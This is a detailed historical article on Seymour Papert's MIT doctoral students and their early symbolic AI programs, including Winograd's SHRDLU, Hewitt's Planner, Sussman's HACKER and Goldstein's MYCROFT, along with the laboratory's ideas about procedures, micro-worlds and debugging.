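# Seymour Papert's doctoral students in artificial intelligence: Winograd, Sussman, Goldstein and others

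## Papert's ideas about thinking and the students he supervised

Seymour Papert (1928–2016) was a mathematician who led the Artificial Intelligence Laboratory at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) with Marvin Minsky. While they led it, its graduate students wrote some of the best-known early AI programs. Papert was the doctoral adviser of several of these students. Terry Winograd wrote SHRDLU, which conversed in typed English about toy blocks. Gerald Sussman wrote HACKER, which planned how to stack such blocks and repaired its plans when they failed. Ira Goldstein wrote MYCROFT, which found the mistakes in beginners' drawing programs. All three programs belong to symbolic AI, which builds intelligence from explicit symbols and rules for manipulating them.

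Papert came from Pretoria and took a degree in philosophy, then a doctorate in mathematics, at the University of the Witwatersrand, where he was also a leading anti-apartheid activist. He earned a second mathematics doctorate at Cambridge, then went to Geneva to work with Jean Piaget, the psychologist who studied how children come to understand number, space and cause. He joined MIT in 1963, according to the MIT News obituary, *Professor Emeritus Seymour Papert, pioneer of constructionist learning, dies at 88*, and became professor of applied mathematics four years later. Shortly after that, Minsky, the laboratory's founding director, made him co-director. They wrote *Perceptrons* (1969), a mathematical study of the limits of simple neural networks, and Papert quarrelled publicly with the philosopher Hubert Dreyfus, a critic of AI. Piaget, however, had changed Papert's direction. In *Mindstorms*,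 his book on children and computers, Papert (1980) wrote that without Piaget he would have become a "real mathematician". He had left Geneva inspired by how much children learn without being taught, but frustrated that Piaget could tell him so little about how to encourage such learning.

### The laboratory's theory of thinking

Minsky and Papert (1972) gave the fullest statement of the laboratory's beliefs at the time in *Artificial Intelligence Progress Report*, also known as AI Memo 252. Its central claim is that anyone or anything able to solve new problems must be able to "conceive, debug, and execute new procedures". A procedure is a set of instructions that can be run, and to debug one is to fix its errors. So a thinker has to know a good deal about computation, such as how to plan, test and adapt a procedure, though it need not be able to state this knowledge consciously.

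It follows that much knowledge should itself take the form of procedures, an idea called procedural representation. Minsky and Papert make the plainest argument for it in *Proposal to ARPA for Research on Artificial Intelligence at M.I.T., 1971–1972* (1971), addressed to the Defense Department agency that paid for most of the work. Their example is the advice to cross the road if no cars are coming. If the advice is written as a logical formula, a theorem-proving program must try to prove that no car is coming. A pedestrian instead follows a procedure of looking left, looking right, and crossing if no car has appeared.

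Minsky and Papert's second example is the word "near". If the car is near the garage and the garage is near the house, then the car is near the house. This rule fails if applied without limit, because 1 is near 1.001, which is near 1.002, and so on until 1 is near 100. The obvious fix is to add a rule against applying the first one more than about four times, unless there is some reason to think the distances are still of the same size. They held that no ordinary logical system could express this second rule, which is about reasoning. Planner, a programming language by Papert's student Carl Hewitt, could express it. The example arguably proves less than they wanted. It shows that a reasoner needs advice on when to use a fact, but a system could store that advice alongside plain facts without turning the facts into programs.

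Minsky and Papert proposed organising these procedures as a heterarchy, which they explained by comparison with human specialists in a large organisation. Usually, somebody divides the problem into stages beforehand, and each specialist completes one stage and hands on the result. In a heterarchy, the specialists can consult one another midway and send the problem back for more study. In a program, this means that two procedures may each call the other, so neither is properly a part of the other. Free consultation can become chaotic without a background of conventions, and Minsky and Papert admitted that the theory of such conventions was at an early stage. Their new vision system, which the laboratory had rebuilt along these lines, still ran like a string of separate programs, with a bottleneck between finding lines and interpreting scenes.

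Much AI research had dealt with puzzles, games and theorem proving, and Minsky and Papert thought theorem proving had drifted from its original purpose. Researchers in that field wanted deductive methods that would work on any subject. Their programs worked fairly well on small, tidy bodies of fact but slowed to a stop as the number of facts grew. Minsky and Papert thought it more promising to work on knowledge of particular subjects and ways of organising it. For that they wanted "micro-worlds", small artificial domains that could be described completely to a program. Their two favourites were the blocks world, a table with toy blocks on it, and the world of children's stories.

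Minsky and Papert admitted that a mini-world is false in almost every detail, but argued that engineers work the same way. An engineer starts by assuming that all bodies are rigid and that there is no friction, and gets the absurd answer that the system offers infinite resistance at some frequency. The engineer recognises this as a sign of resonance and studies that frequency with a slightly less false model that includes damping. But this engineer knows when to leave the simple model and which of its results to trust. The laboratory did not yet know how to program this knowledge, which Minsky and Papert called a central problem of the field. The plan was to build many mini-worlds and join them, but in October 1971 nobody there had joined even two. Even extending a single mini-world was hard. In Winograd's blocks world, every object rests on exactly one support, so an arch does not fit. All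 the rules about building relied on single support, so they expected that adding arches piece by piece would be hard.

Minsky and Papert proposed that each useful practice trial changes the structure of the learner's program, and that improvement only looks smooth from outside. Many psychologists instead treated practice as gradual strengthening, in which each trial slightly increases some quantity. Minsky and Papert wrote that a child takes perhaps fifteen minutes to learn to walk on stilts, but five if somebody says to keep pulling the stilts up. The figures sound anecdotal, and they conceded that their view was extreme. They also compared learning to learn with debugging a complex program, and added that AI researchers had so far paid the subject little attention. Sussman and Goldstein both went on to study it.

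Minsky and Papert drew support from Piaget's experiments. If you pour water from one jar into a taller, thinner one in front of a child of four or five, the child will usually say the tall jar has more. A child of seven will say it is the same water. The usual explanation was that younger children cannot yet reason past appearances. Minsky and Papert thought that the younger child reasons well enough but picks the wrong description. The child compares heights, a rule that works for sharing a bottle of Coke between two identical glasses. In their view, the older child has gained a procedure for choosing among descriptions, debugged well enough to rely on. They wrote out the steps such a procedure might take but did not offer a program that ran them.

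### LOGO, the turtle and the value of bugs

Papert created LOGO, a programming language for children, with Wally Feurzeig and Cynthia Solomon in the late 1960s. In its first long trial, which Papert recounted in *Mindstorms*, twelve "average" seventh-graders in Lexington, Massachusetts, worked with it for a year in 1968–69 instead of their normal mathematics. The language had no graphics then, and the pupils wrote programs that turned English into Pig Latin, played strategy games or generated concrete poetry.

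Papert wanted much younger children to program as well, and doubted that such topics would hold their interest. So he proposed the turtle, a small robot or screen cursor that draws lines at the child's command. FORWARD 100 moves it a hundred steps and RIGHT 90 turns it 90 degrees to the right on the spot, so repeating the pair four times draws a square. The child can then name the sequence and use that name as a new command. LOGO can also represent its own procedures as lists, which mattered to programmers because it lets one procedure build, change and run another.

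Almost no program works the first time, and Papert thought this was the best thing about programming for children. He wrote that many children are held back by the belief that you have either "got it" or "got it wrong". Someone debugging a program instead asks the better question of whether it can be fixed. A child who finds a bug, describes it and discusses it with other people is thinking about thinking.

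Papert also used the idea to explain why children learn some skills later than others. Around the world, children asked to make every possible pair from beads of several colours fail until they are eleven or twelve, some five years after they can deal with number in the way the egg and water experiments require. Piaget attributed the delay to a later stage of development. Papert saw the task as a short program that takes one colour, forms all its pairs, does the same for each other colour, and then removes the duplicates, which is a debugging step. He argued that children learn this late because their cultures are rich in numbers and poor in procedures, and that children who grow up with computers might even learn it before number. He recognised that studies across more than a hundred societies could not settle the matter, since none of those societies had computers in children's daily lives.

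### The students

The Mathematics Genealogy Project, a database of who supervised whom, lists 24 students on its page *Seymour Aubrey Papert*. Thirteen finished between 1967 and 1977: Joel Moses (1967), Wendell Beyer and Harriet Fell (1969), Arnold Griffith, David Perkins and Terry Winograd (1970), William Henneman, Carl Hewitt and Shyh-Horng Wang (1971), Gerald Sussman (1973), Ira Goldstein (1974), and Benjamin Kuipers and Edwina Michener (1977). Barbara White followed in 1981 and Gary Drescher in 1989. The other nine, including Mitchel Resnick (1992) and Uri Wilensky (1993), finished between 1991 and 2000 and belong mostly to Papert's later career in education research.

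These are the theses that matter most for AI. The last column shows whether the same database also counts the student as Minsky's.

| Student | Year | Program | What it did | Also under Minsky? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Moses | 1967 | SIN | Solved integrals from calculus in symbols | Yes |
| Winograd | 1970 | SHRDLU | Conversed in English about a blocks world | No |
| Hewitt | 1971 | Planner | A language for stating goals and advice on reaching them | No |
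| Sussman | 1973 | HACKER | Wrote and debugged block-stacking procedures | Yes |
| Goldstein | 1974 | MYCROFT | Debugged simple turtle programs | No |
| Kuipers | 1977 | TOUR | Modelled how people learn their way around a city | Yes |
| Drescher | 1989 | Schema mechanism | Learned about objects from the actions of a simulated infant | No |

### The problem of credit

MIT's entry for Winograd's *Procedures as a representation for data in a computer program* (1970) lists Papert as the adviser, and a library's catalogue entry for Sussman's *A computational model of skill acquisition* (1973) names only him besides Sussman. But both degrees were in the Department of Mathematics, and Papert was a professor of applied mathematics, so his name on a thesis may partly reflect which professor could sign it.

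Sussman, Moses and Kuipers also appear as Minsky's students on the Mathematics Genealogy Project's *Marvin Lee Minsky* page. Academic Tree's *Gerald Jay Sussman* page lists both Minsky and Papert as Sussman's mentors, and the Mathematics Genealogy Project's *Benjamin Jack Kuipers* page lists Minsky first and Papert second as Kuipers's advisers. Some accounts also name Hewitt as Minsky's student. Papert's students did not always agree with him. In his acknowledgements to *Mindstorms*, Papert included Goldstein among the people whose disagreements with him over the use of computers had always been valuable.

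Minsky and Papert signed both the proposal and the progress report, so the writings of the period do not separate the two men either. Apart from Winograd's and Hewitt's, most of the student work they drew on in the progress report came from people on Minsky's list: Thomas Evans on analogies, Adolfo Guzman on vision, Patrick Winston on learning from examples and Eugene Charniak on children's stories.

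A further difficulty is that Winograd's thesis came before the progress report, so where the two agree, Minsky and Papert may have been learning from their student. The thesis is from 1970, though many references give 1971 because the laboratory issued it as a report that year. The progress report is dated 1 January 1972, but its text had already appeared in a 1971 report by Project MAC, the larger MIT computing project to which the laboratory had once belonged. Minsky and Papert adapted four sections of the progress report largely from the thesis, and in the proposal they described Winograd's program as the first major example of the new style of programming.

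Papert has a stronger claim to the ideas that came from work with children. In the proposal, Minsky and Papert traced much of their new thinking about how to organise knowledge in programs to their work on educating children. They wrote as "we", but it was Papert who had worked in Geneva and then on LOGO. The timing also fits. According to MIT News, Papert suggested in 1968, five years before Sussman's thesis, that programming and debugging could help children think about their own thinking.

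From here on, an idea is attributed to Papert only if the student credits him with it, in the thesis or elsewhere, or if it comes from his own work on LOGO and children. This test is strict and will miss whatever he passed on only in conversation. The study of bugs is attributed to him by default because it comes from his LOGO work with children. Procedural representation, heterarchy and the blocks world are treated as shared ideas of the laboratory unless a student credits Papert.

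## SHRDLU and Planner, 1968–1973: understanding English through procedures

Winograd wrote SHRDLU at MIT between 1968 and 1970. Its reasoning relied on Planner, the language Hewitt was designing in the same years.

### Planner and the languages that followed it

Hewitt's *Description and Theoretical Analysis (Using Schemata) of PLANNER* (1972) presented Planner as a language for proving theorems and manipulating models in a robot. Each rule in Planner is a small procedure with a pattern that describes the goals it can achieve. To record that one way to show X is to show Y, you write a procedure whose pattern matches X. When another part of the program sets a goal that fits the pattern, Planner runs the procedure, which sets Y as a subgoal. Another procedure may match Y, and so on until the subgoals match facts in the database. The part of the program that sets a goal doesn't have to name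 the procedure that achieves it.

Planner also backs up automatically when a choice fails, so the programmer doesn't have to write loops to try the alternatives. Winograd illustrated this in *A Procedural Model of Language Understanding* (1973) with the phrase "a red cube which supports a pyramid". SHRDLU turned such a phrase into five goals: find a block, check that it is red, check that its sides are equal, find a pyramid, and check that the block supports the pyramid. If the first block is green, Planner returns to the last point where it had a choice and tries another block. If a red cube does not support the first pyramid, Planner tries the other pyramids before moving on to another block.

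SHRDLU ran on Micro-Planner, a working subset of Planner that Winograd's thesis credited to himself, Sussman and Eugene Charniak. Hewitt abandoned the full Planner design described in his own thesis in late 1972, when he and his students invented the actor model, in which a program consists of independent parts that send each other messages. By then the idea behind Planner had spread beyond MIT. Minsky and Papert (1973), in *Proposal to ARPA for Continued Research on A.I. for 1973*, listed six groups that used Planner-like languages, including ones at Stanford, Carnegie-Mellon and Edinburgh.

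Meanwhile, at MIT, Sussman and Drew McDermott, another graduate student, had produced a replacement for Planner called CONNIVER. Planner's automatic backing up works well when each choice is plainly right or wrong. But when Planner undoes a failed choice, it normally loses the information gathered after making it. It also holds only one possibility at a time, so a program cannot easily compare two.

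McDermott was writing TOPLE, a program that took in simple statements and looked for the most plausible interpretation. The sentence "Her father hated Tom, but she loved him anyway" does not settle which man "him" means, so the program has to compare guesses. In TOPLE, a procedure in difficulty could pass information back to the procedure that had called it, which could supply advice or try something else. TOPLE could also build a hypothetical world to test an interpretation. Minsky and Papert wrote that CONNIVER allowed this kind of cross-reference between the parts of a problem-solving process. Several students were already rewriting parts of SHRDLU in CONNIVER so that SHRDLU could handle hypothetical situations, plausible reasoning and more tenses.

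### The parts of SHRDLU

The user typed at a teletype and watched a simulated robot hand move blocks and pyramids around a screen. Winograd never connected the program to a real arm. SHRDLU had a vocabulary of about 200 words and took 10 or 15 seconds on average to respond.

SHRDLU's description of the scene was a list of simple facts, such as that B1 is a block, that B1 is red and that B1 supports B2. Most of the rest of its knowledge was stored as procedures. Winograd argued that earlier language programs had stored their knowledge as lists of rules, patterns and formulas, so a particular fact could only indirectly influence how they understood a sentence. Because a procedure can call any other procedure, a program can pause while parsing a phrase to check whether the phrase makes sense. People seem to do something similar with the sentence "He gave the boy plants to water". Nobody gets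 stuck on "boy plants" as a kind of plant, although "house plants" would be fine in the same position.

Winograd wrote the grammar in PROGRAMMAR, a language he designed for the purpose. Each kind of unit, such as a clause or a noun group, has its own program, which searches the words ahead for a unit of that kind and calls other programs to find the parts. The word "and" has a program too. In "the giraffe ate the apples and peaches", the parser has just finished a noun when it reaches "and", so the program looks for another noun. In "the giraffe ate the apples and drank the vodka", no noun comes next, so the program tries other units until it finds that a second verb phrase fits. Winograd thought this might also explain why "I saw Ed with Steve" can become "Whom did you see Ed with?" but "I saw Ed and Steve" cannot become "Whom did you see Ed and?" In the second question, no words follow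 "and" for its program to parse.

The grammar drew on the linguist Michael Halliday's systemic grammar, which treats a sentence as a set of choices for conveying meaning. Noam Chomsky's theory, then dominant at MIT, concentrated on rules that transform one sentence structure into another. In Halliday's theory, a clause either stands alone or is part of something larger. A clause that stands alone is declarative, imperative or interrogative, and an interrogative clause asks either for a yes or no or for something like a place or a person. Halliday's approach suited Winograd because the programs that worked out meaning could look up these choices directly and ignore the finer details of the parse. The choices describe a sentence's form but not its use, so SHRDLU needed further rules to treat the question "Will you please stack up both of the red blocks" as a command.

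Each word's meaning was also a program. The entry for "cube" simply specified a block with equal sides. The meaning of "contain" depended on the container, because a box contains a pyramid placed inside it, but a stack contains a cube as one of its parts. "Pick up" meant to grasp and raise a single object, but to put several objects away in the box. The entry for "one" searched the earlier conversation and had to work out that "a big red block and a little one" refers to a little red block, not a little big red block or a little block of any colour.

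According to *Winograd's SHRDLU*, a set of course notes, the program's parser followed one grammatical structure at a time and looked for another only when it ran into trouble, while its meaning programs carried several senses of a word forward together. Four words with three senses each would give 81 combinations. SHRDLU reduced such numbers using rough categories such as "physical object" and "animate", which are enough to rule out reading "green ball" with "green" meaning unripe and "ball" meaning a dance.

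The deductive part consisted of Micro-Planner procedures for acting in the blocks world. To grasp a block, for example, SHRDLU first checked that the hand could move it, then whether the hand already held it. If the hand held something else, the procedure set a subgoal of getting rid of that object. To do this, SHRDLU searched for an empty place on the table and then moved the hand there.

SHRDLU kept a record of the conversation and of its own past actions. When the user told it to grasp "the pyramid", it replied that it did not understand which one, since the scene contained three. Shortly afterwards it accepted a question about "the pyramid", because its previous answer had mentioned a blue one. It also assumed that users would not ask about something they had just shown they knew. If a user asked whether there was a block on a green table and then asked "What color is it?", SHRDLU took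 "it" to mean the block, because the user had already called the table green.

### One ambiguous command, step by step

Line 34 of Winograd's published dialogue is "put the blue pyramid on the block in the box". The user might want SHRDLU to take the pyramid that is on the block and put it into the box, or to take the pyramid and put it onto the block that is in the box. The grammar permits both. Winograd explained how the program chose:

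1. The grammar recognises a command with the verb "put" and looks for a noun group that identifies the thing to move. It comes up with "the blue pyramid on the block".
2. Before going any further, it calls the meaning programs. The word "the" implies a particular object, so they ask the deductive part for a blue pyramid that rests on a block.
3. A search of the facts about the scene finds no such object. The blue pyramid is in the box, and the box itself supports it.
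4. This failure sends the parser back. It tries the shorter noun group "the blue pyramid", which does match an object.
5. The parser then takes "on the block in the box" as a single phrase that names a place. The box holds only one block, the blue one, so this phrase also picks out one object.
6. SHRDLU turns the result into a Planner goal, moves the pyramid, adds the event to its memory and types "OK".

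If the blue pyramid had been standing on a block outside the box, the search in step 3 would have succeeded, and the same words would have led SHRDLU to put the pyramid into the box. This is the best argument for letting grammar, meaning and reasoning call one another, because a parser that finished before consulting the scene could not have chosen between the two readings. But SHRDLU could treat a failed search as proof that the user meant something else only because its list of objects in the mini-world was complete. In an ordinary room, a failed search might just mean that the program had not yet detected the pyramid.

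### Answering "why"

Earlier in the dialogue, the user asked for a stack made of both red blocks and either a green cube or a pyramid. To build it, SHRDLU had to move a green pyramid off a red cube. The user later asked when it had picked up that pyramid, and then asked "why" five times in a row. The answers follow the goals that were active at the time, from the bottom of this list to the top:

- Stack up the red cube, a large red block and a large green cube
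  - Put the red cube on a large green cube
    - Clear off the red cube
      - Get rid of the green pyramid
        - Pick up the green pyramid

SHRDLU set up each goal to achieve the one above it, so it could answer "why" by moving up one level. The first answer was "To get rid of it", the second was to clean off the red cube, and so on. When the user reached the top goal and asked again, SHRDLU replied, "Because you asked me to." It answered "how" by listing the steps directly below a goal.

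Unlike many people's explanations of their own actions, these are accurate, because they come from a record of the calls that produced the action. They also differ from the replies of ELIZA, Joseph Weizenbaum's 1960s program, which imitated a psychiatrist by rearranging the user's own words. But SHRDLU could report only which goal had led to which, not why its procedures were the right ones.

### What it could not do

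When the user asked whether a pyramid can support a pyramid, SHRDLU searched the scene for an example, found none and answered that it did not know. The user then told it to stack up two pyramids. SHRDLU tried, failed and replied that it couldn't. Winograd explained that the program could not examine its own procedures, even though they determined what it could do. This seems a real drawback of procedural representation. If SHRDLU had stored the plain fact that nothing can rest on a pyramid, it could have used that fact both to answer the question and to guide the building, whereas knowledge contained in a building procedure helps only with building.

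Users could define some new terms in English. SHRDLU accepted a definition of a "steeple" as a stack of two green cubes and a pyramid, reported that the scene contained none, and built one on request. But a steeple was a new arrangement of objects the program already had procedures for, and a programmer still had to write the code for any really new ability.

Winograd himself named two basic shortcomings in SHRDLU. One was that its control structure did not let grammar and meaning work as equal partners, although the program carried out the different kinds of analysis side by side. People can understand "skid, crash, hospital" with almost no grammar, and can often follow the structure of a sentence whose words they don't know. Winograd thought that researchers had much to learn about how to write programs that combined grammar and meaning as equals.

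His other complaint was that SHRDLU had almost no model of the person it was talking to. Suppose someone says, "I dropped a bottle of Coke on the table and it broke." "It" means the table if they have just asked for the toolbox, but the bottle if they have just asked for the furniture polish. To work this out, a listener has to consider what the speaker is trying to achieve and know that toolboxes are no help with broken glass. SHRDLU made a very small start on modeling the speaker by assuming that people do not ask questions they have just answered themselves.

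Dave McDonald, Winograd's first research student at MIT, recalls on the website *SHRDLU resurrection* that Winograd rushed to get SHRDLU ready for his thesis defence and patched the machine code directly, without copying the changes back into the Lisp source. McDonald and three others later rewrote much of the program. By 1973 the laboratory was turning SHRDLU from a demonstration into a documented system that other researchers could use over the ARPA network.

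### The forecast of 1973

In their 1973 proposal, Minsky and Papert called SHRDLU the "latest clear break-through" in getting machines to understand English. They credited the laboratory's working hypothesis that a machine must first be able to understand something, and that the way to achieve this is to give it thorough knowledge of a mini-world. Other groups had begun to use SHRDLU as an English front end for their own programs, but Minsky and Papert pointed out that these uses did not go beyond SHRDLU's existing abilities.

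Minsky and Papert then wrote that a better program would make significant use of tense, modality (the difference between what is possible, probable and necessary), and indirect reference, as in "He thinks that...". SHRDLU could already answer questions about the past, such as whether it had touched a pyramid before some other event. But English tenses do not correspond neatly to times. "I see my advisor Thursday" refers to one meeting, and "I see my advisor Thursdays" to a habit. Minsky and Papert also wanted a program that could use common sense to fill in what people leave unsaid. For language, they thought the most important milestone was to extend SHRDLU by describing the extension to it in English, and they expected this to be harder than the others.

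The laboratory committed itself most firmly to a demonstration that combined language, vision and action. A person would tell a robot that they thought a circuit board had a faulty diode, probably the third in the row on the left, and ask it to check the part and replace it if necessary. The robot would have no diagram of the board and no special markings, and the instruction would be in any English that a human technician would find clear. Phrases such as "I think" and "probably" matter because the robot would use them to judge how far to trust the speaker's diagnosis.

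Minsky and Papert declined to give dates but wrote that they "would be surprised" if any milestone took as much as three years. The proposal is dated June 1973, so they expected to reach every milestone by the middle of 1976. That does not appear to have happened, as there is no known demonstration from those years of a robot repairing an unfamiliar circuit board on such instructions, or of SHRDLU acquiring new abilities from a description in English. Winograd moved to Stanford in 1973. In March 1974 he gave the talks published that year as *Five Lectures on Artificial Intelligence*, which described SHRDLU but concentrated on open problems. He later concluded that the difficulty lay in the approach itself.

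Minsky and Papert based the forecast on their belief that intelligence has many parts, though fewer than an Apollo mission, and that the laboratory had already considered a significant fraction of them. Progress would then mostly mean working through the rest. But less than two years earlier, they had admitted that nobody at the laboratory had managed to join even two mini-worlds, and the circuit-board task required joining language, vision and electronics. They may have estimated the number of parts fairly well but badly underestimated the work of connecting them.

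### What SHRDLU owed to Papert

SHRDLU fits Papert's programme well because it stores knowledge as procedures and works only within a mini-world. Winograd even wrote that the basic ideas of programming, such as procedures that call themselves or other procedures, are central to all cognitive processes, a claim Papert could easily have made. These similarities suggest Papert's influence, but they don't establish how much credit he deserves.

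The direct evidence suggests that Winograd drew his ideas more from others than from Papert. In the acknowledgements to his thesis, Winograd thanked Hewitt for introducing him to Planner, and Charniak and Sussman for their work on Micro-Planner and for many hours of discussion about language and meaning. He thanked Minsky and Michael Fischer, another professor, for suggestions and criticisms. He thanked Papert "for supervising the thesis" but didn't mention any of Papert's ideas. These acknowledgements are fairly specific about what most of the others contributed, though acknowledgements are often a formality.

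Winograd told the story in more detail thirty years later, in a February 2000 interview published as Vendelø (2002), *An Interview with Terry A. Winograd*. He had applied to MIT after reading Minsky on artificial intelligence, but first spent a year in London on a Fulbright grant, where he chose Halliday's department from the catalogues of British universities. He called that year his "direct source of inspiration". It also gave him training in linguistics that he could hardly have acquired at MIT, because Minsky's and Chomsky's groups were openly hostile to each other. When he told Chomsky's students at parties that he worked in the AI Lab, they would turn around and walk away. Minsky wanted him to show that Minsky's students could do better linguistics than Chomsky's.

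Winograd arrived at the blocks world largely by ruling out other subjects. Bill Woods at Harvard was building a language program around airline reservations, which did not interest Winograd. Minsky suggested children's stories because he thought they were much simpler than stories for adults, but Winograd doubted it. Others in the laboratory were building robots that moved real blocks around a table, so a program that talked about moving blocks was a natural choice. Winograd could not remember whether he or Minsky had thought of it.

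Winograd did not mention Papert in the interview. The omission is some evidence that Papert had little influence on him, but Vendelø asked directly about Minsky and never about Papert, and Winograd was recalling events from three decades earlier. His description of the laboratory may be stronger evidence. He remembered a place where people built things to see what they would do, virtuoso programmers were the most respected figures, and theories of human thinking had little prestige. If that is right, Papert's ideas about children and learning can't have been the common starting point for everyone's work.

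A remark by Minsky and Papert in the 1973 proposal makes it hard to argue that LOGO shaped Planner or SHRDLU. They wrote that the languages they were developing for children and the languages for AI research now needed the same improvements, and that they hoped to design one language for both. Until then, they said, the work with children had been "too tentative" for the two efforts to influence each other, which puts the start of that exchange after both Planner and SHRDLU. They were writing about programming languages, however, and two years earlier they had traced much of their thinking about organising knowledge to their work with children.

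## Programs that debug and learn: Sussman, Goldstein and Drescher, 1972–1989

SHRDLU needed a programmer to write the code for any really new ability. Sussman and Goldstein each tried to automate part of the programmer's job, Sussman with HACKER in the blocks world and Goldstein with MYCROFT in the turtle world. Drescher, who finished fifteen years after Goldstein, drew on Piaget's account of infancy to build a program that had to discover for itself that objects persist.

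### How HACKER wrote a procedure

In *Progress Report*, Sussman (1973) said he relied heavily on introspection about how he programmed. In his account, a programmer usually knows the problem but not the exact algorithm, and normally patches an older program that almost does the job. Sussman concluded that writing a program can generally be treated as debugging an existing one.

HACKER kept its procedures in what Sussman's thesis called an "Answer Library", indexed by the kinds of problem they solved. Given a problem, it first searched this library for a procedure. If it found none, it wrote one from its knowledge of blocks and programming, ran it, and patched it if it failed. It could then generalise the new procedure and add it to the library, so its performance improved with practice.

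At the start, HACKER had one very limited procedure for getting one block onto another. The procedure called PUTON, the basic command for moving a block. A comment beside the call listed what PUTON needed, which was a clear top on the block to be moved and enough space on the other block. Suppose that A must go on B, but C is sitting on A:

1. HACKER runs the procedure, and PUTON stops with an error because C is on A.
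2. HACKER checks the comment against the scene and finds that the top of A is not clear. It adds code to the procedure that achieves each of the listed conditions before calling PUTON.
3. It starts again from the new code and now needs a way to clear A. The library has none, so HACKER looks up the definition, which is that a block is clear if nothing is on it.
4. One of its general programming tricks deals with goals of the form "there is no object that does this". The trick is to go through all the objects that do and change each one. HACKER therefore writes a loop over the blocks on A.
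5. A block is no longer on A if it is on something else, so HACKER adds code to choose another place and picks the table.
6. Putting C on the table is another case of putting one thing on another, so the new routine calls the procedure that HACKER started with. C goes onto the table and A goes onto B.

HACKER now had a better procedure for stacking and a general one for clearing. Sussman pointed out that the clearing routine, which had come from a single failure, would also work unchanged when several blocks sat on A or when those blocks had others on top of them.

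### Fifty tricks

HACKER could generalise like this because Sussman had separated facts about blocks, such as the definition of a clear top, from knowledge about programming. The trick in step 4 is of the second kind and would work equally well for files or appointments. Sussman hoped that "perhaps 50" such tricks would cover almost all programming knowledge, so that a new subject would require only new facts. To teach HACKER about towers of three blocks, for example, he only had to define one as X on Y and Y on Z.

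Minsky and Papert liked this idea because people already use spatial tricks for problems that are not spatial. Rearranging the objects on a crowded surface can make room for another one, and a computer can make room in its memory in much the same way, by moving scattered blocks of data together.

Sussman tested the separation on the harder problem of finding space. A block can be cleared in only one way, but there are several ways to make space on one, and none always works. HACKER could trace a lack of space to clutter, meaning objects that no part of the program needed to keep there, or to badly placed objects. To handle this, Sussman added many facts about blocks but only a few programming tricks, as he had hoped. Still, he chose both the tricks and the problems, and worked in a single mini-world, so this is weak evidence for a total of about 50 tricks.

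### Protection

Sussman wrote that in step 5 HACKER chose the table "by magic of its own". A bad choice can ruin the plan. Minsky and Papert gave the example of a program that must put a blue block on a green one that has a pyramid on top. The program correctly removes the pyramid, but puts it on the blue block. The hand can lift only one object at a time, so it can't move the blue block.

Sussman's remedy for this was more general than telling the program never to put anything on a block it was about to move. HACKER could "protect" a condition, so that any attempt to change it would cause an error until HACKER lifted the protection. The advice then became to protect everything the main goal needs before starting on a subgoal, a rule that isn't specific to blocks. Minsky and Papert thought it showed that the most useful generalisations are often about the structure of procedures, whereas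 other researchers might have looked for axioms about objects and relations.

Protection also helped HACKER find bugs. Asked for a tower with A on B and B on C, it wrote a procedure that achieved the two conditions in that order. The procedure put A on B and protected the result. It then had to clear B before moving it onto C, but the protection prevented it from moving A. HACKER worked back through the active goals to check whether another choice could have avoided the conflict, such as looking for space on C before clearing B. Sussman remarked that a Planner program would have tried this and failed, but HACKER would determine that B had to be clear in either case. The only remaining choice was to reverse the two steps, so the corrected procedure built the tower from the bottom up.

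HACKER was also meant to learn from programs that succeeded clumsily. Suppose blocks A and B must both go on block C. HACKER puts A in the middle of C for stability, which leaves no space for B, so it pushes A to the edge and then adds B. This achieves the goal, but HACKER has moved A twice with nothing in between, which suggests that the first move was wrong. It edits the procedure to put A at the edge straight away. The edit saves a move and can also prevent a harder one, since if the task had also required a block on top of A, HACKER might have had to push a small tower.

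When Sussman wrote the progress report, he had not yet coded the debugging knowledge behind these last two examples. The finished HACKER recognised four types of bug, which Goldstein and Miller (1976), in *Structured Planning and Debugging*, later analysed:

| Bug type | Example | Repair |
|---|---|---|
| Prerequisite missing | A must move, but C is on it | Add code to clear A |
| Prerequisite clobbers brother goal | A is on B, but B must move | Put B in place first |
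| Prerequisite conflicts with brother | A is in the middle of C, so B won't fit | Put A at the edge from the start |
| Strategy clobbers brother | Blocks are packed together to make space, then removing one leaves a gap | Remove blocks before packing the rest |

Goldstein and Miller called HACKER a landmark for treating debugging as an important part of learning, but they thought the four types were an assortment with no theory behind them. They quoted Sussman's thesis, in which he had partly conceded this by calling the bug classifier "an ad hoc program" and admitting that it was hard to extend. They proposed that most of these bugs arose because the planner had treated parts of a problem as independent when they were not.

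### The Sussman anomaly

The tower problem becomes much harder when C starts on top of A and B stands alone on the table. The goal is still A on B and B on C. Planning researchers call this version the Sussman anomaly.

If the program first tries to get A onto B, it moves C to the table and puts A on B. It must then take A off again to get B onto C. If it starts by putting B on C, that takes only one move but leaves A at the bottom of a stack of three. It must then take B off C to free A. The program has to undo whichever subgoal it achieves first in order to achieve the other, so reversing the steps, which repaired the ordinary tower procedure, doesn't help here.

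The solution takes three moves: C to the table, B onto C, and A onto B. The first move is part of the subgoal of getting A onto B, the second achieves the other subgoal, and the third completes the first subgoal. A program that finishes one subgoal before starting the next can't find this plan. If it may undo and redo its work, it can still reach the goal by moving C to the table, putting A on B, taking A off, moving B onto C and putting A back, but that takes five moves.

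The problem is useful because it takes only three blocks to show that good plans for two subgoals do not always combine into a good plan for both. Earl Sacerdoti's NOAH (1975) handled it by leaving the order of steps open until it detected that one would interfere with another. Most later planners can also mix steps from different subgoals.

### MYCROFT and the intended picture

HACKER often detected a bug because PUTON reported an error. A turtle rarely reports errors. It does so if a command would take it off the screen, but not if a program draws a house with the roof beside the walls. To find that bug, a debugger needs information about what the child meant to draw.

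In *Understanding Simple Picture Programs*, Goldstein (1974) therefore gave MYCROFT a description of the intended picture as well as the program. The description, which Goldstein called a model, listed the parts of the picture and relations between them, such as "connected", "left of" and "inside". MYCROFT recorded what the program did as it ran. It also had to work out the programmer's plan, which was how the parts of the program were supposed to produce the parts of the picture. With the plan, MYCROFT could interpret the drawing, list its differences from the model, and look for repairs.

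Some of MYCROFT's repair methods were general, and others were specific to particular geometric relations. The program could also revise its first theory of the plan or the bug if that theory led to unexpected results. HACKER needed less of this kind of interpretation because it wrote its own programs and included comments explaining the purpose of each piece.

Goldstein and Mark Miller, a graduate student at the laboratory, later worked through a repair that shows how a model helps. They did this by hand because they had not yet built PATN and DAPR, the planner and debugger they were designing. In their example, a program that draws a wishing well already exists, and the task is to draw two wells side by side. The new program draws one well, lifts the pen, moves the turtle forward, lowers the pen and draws another, but the second well comes out tilted.

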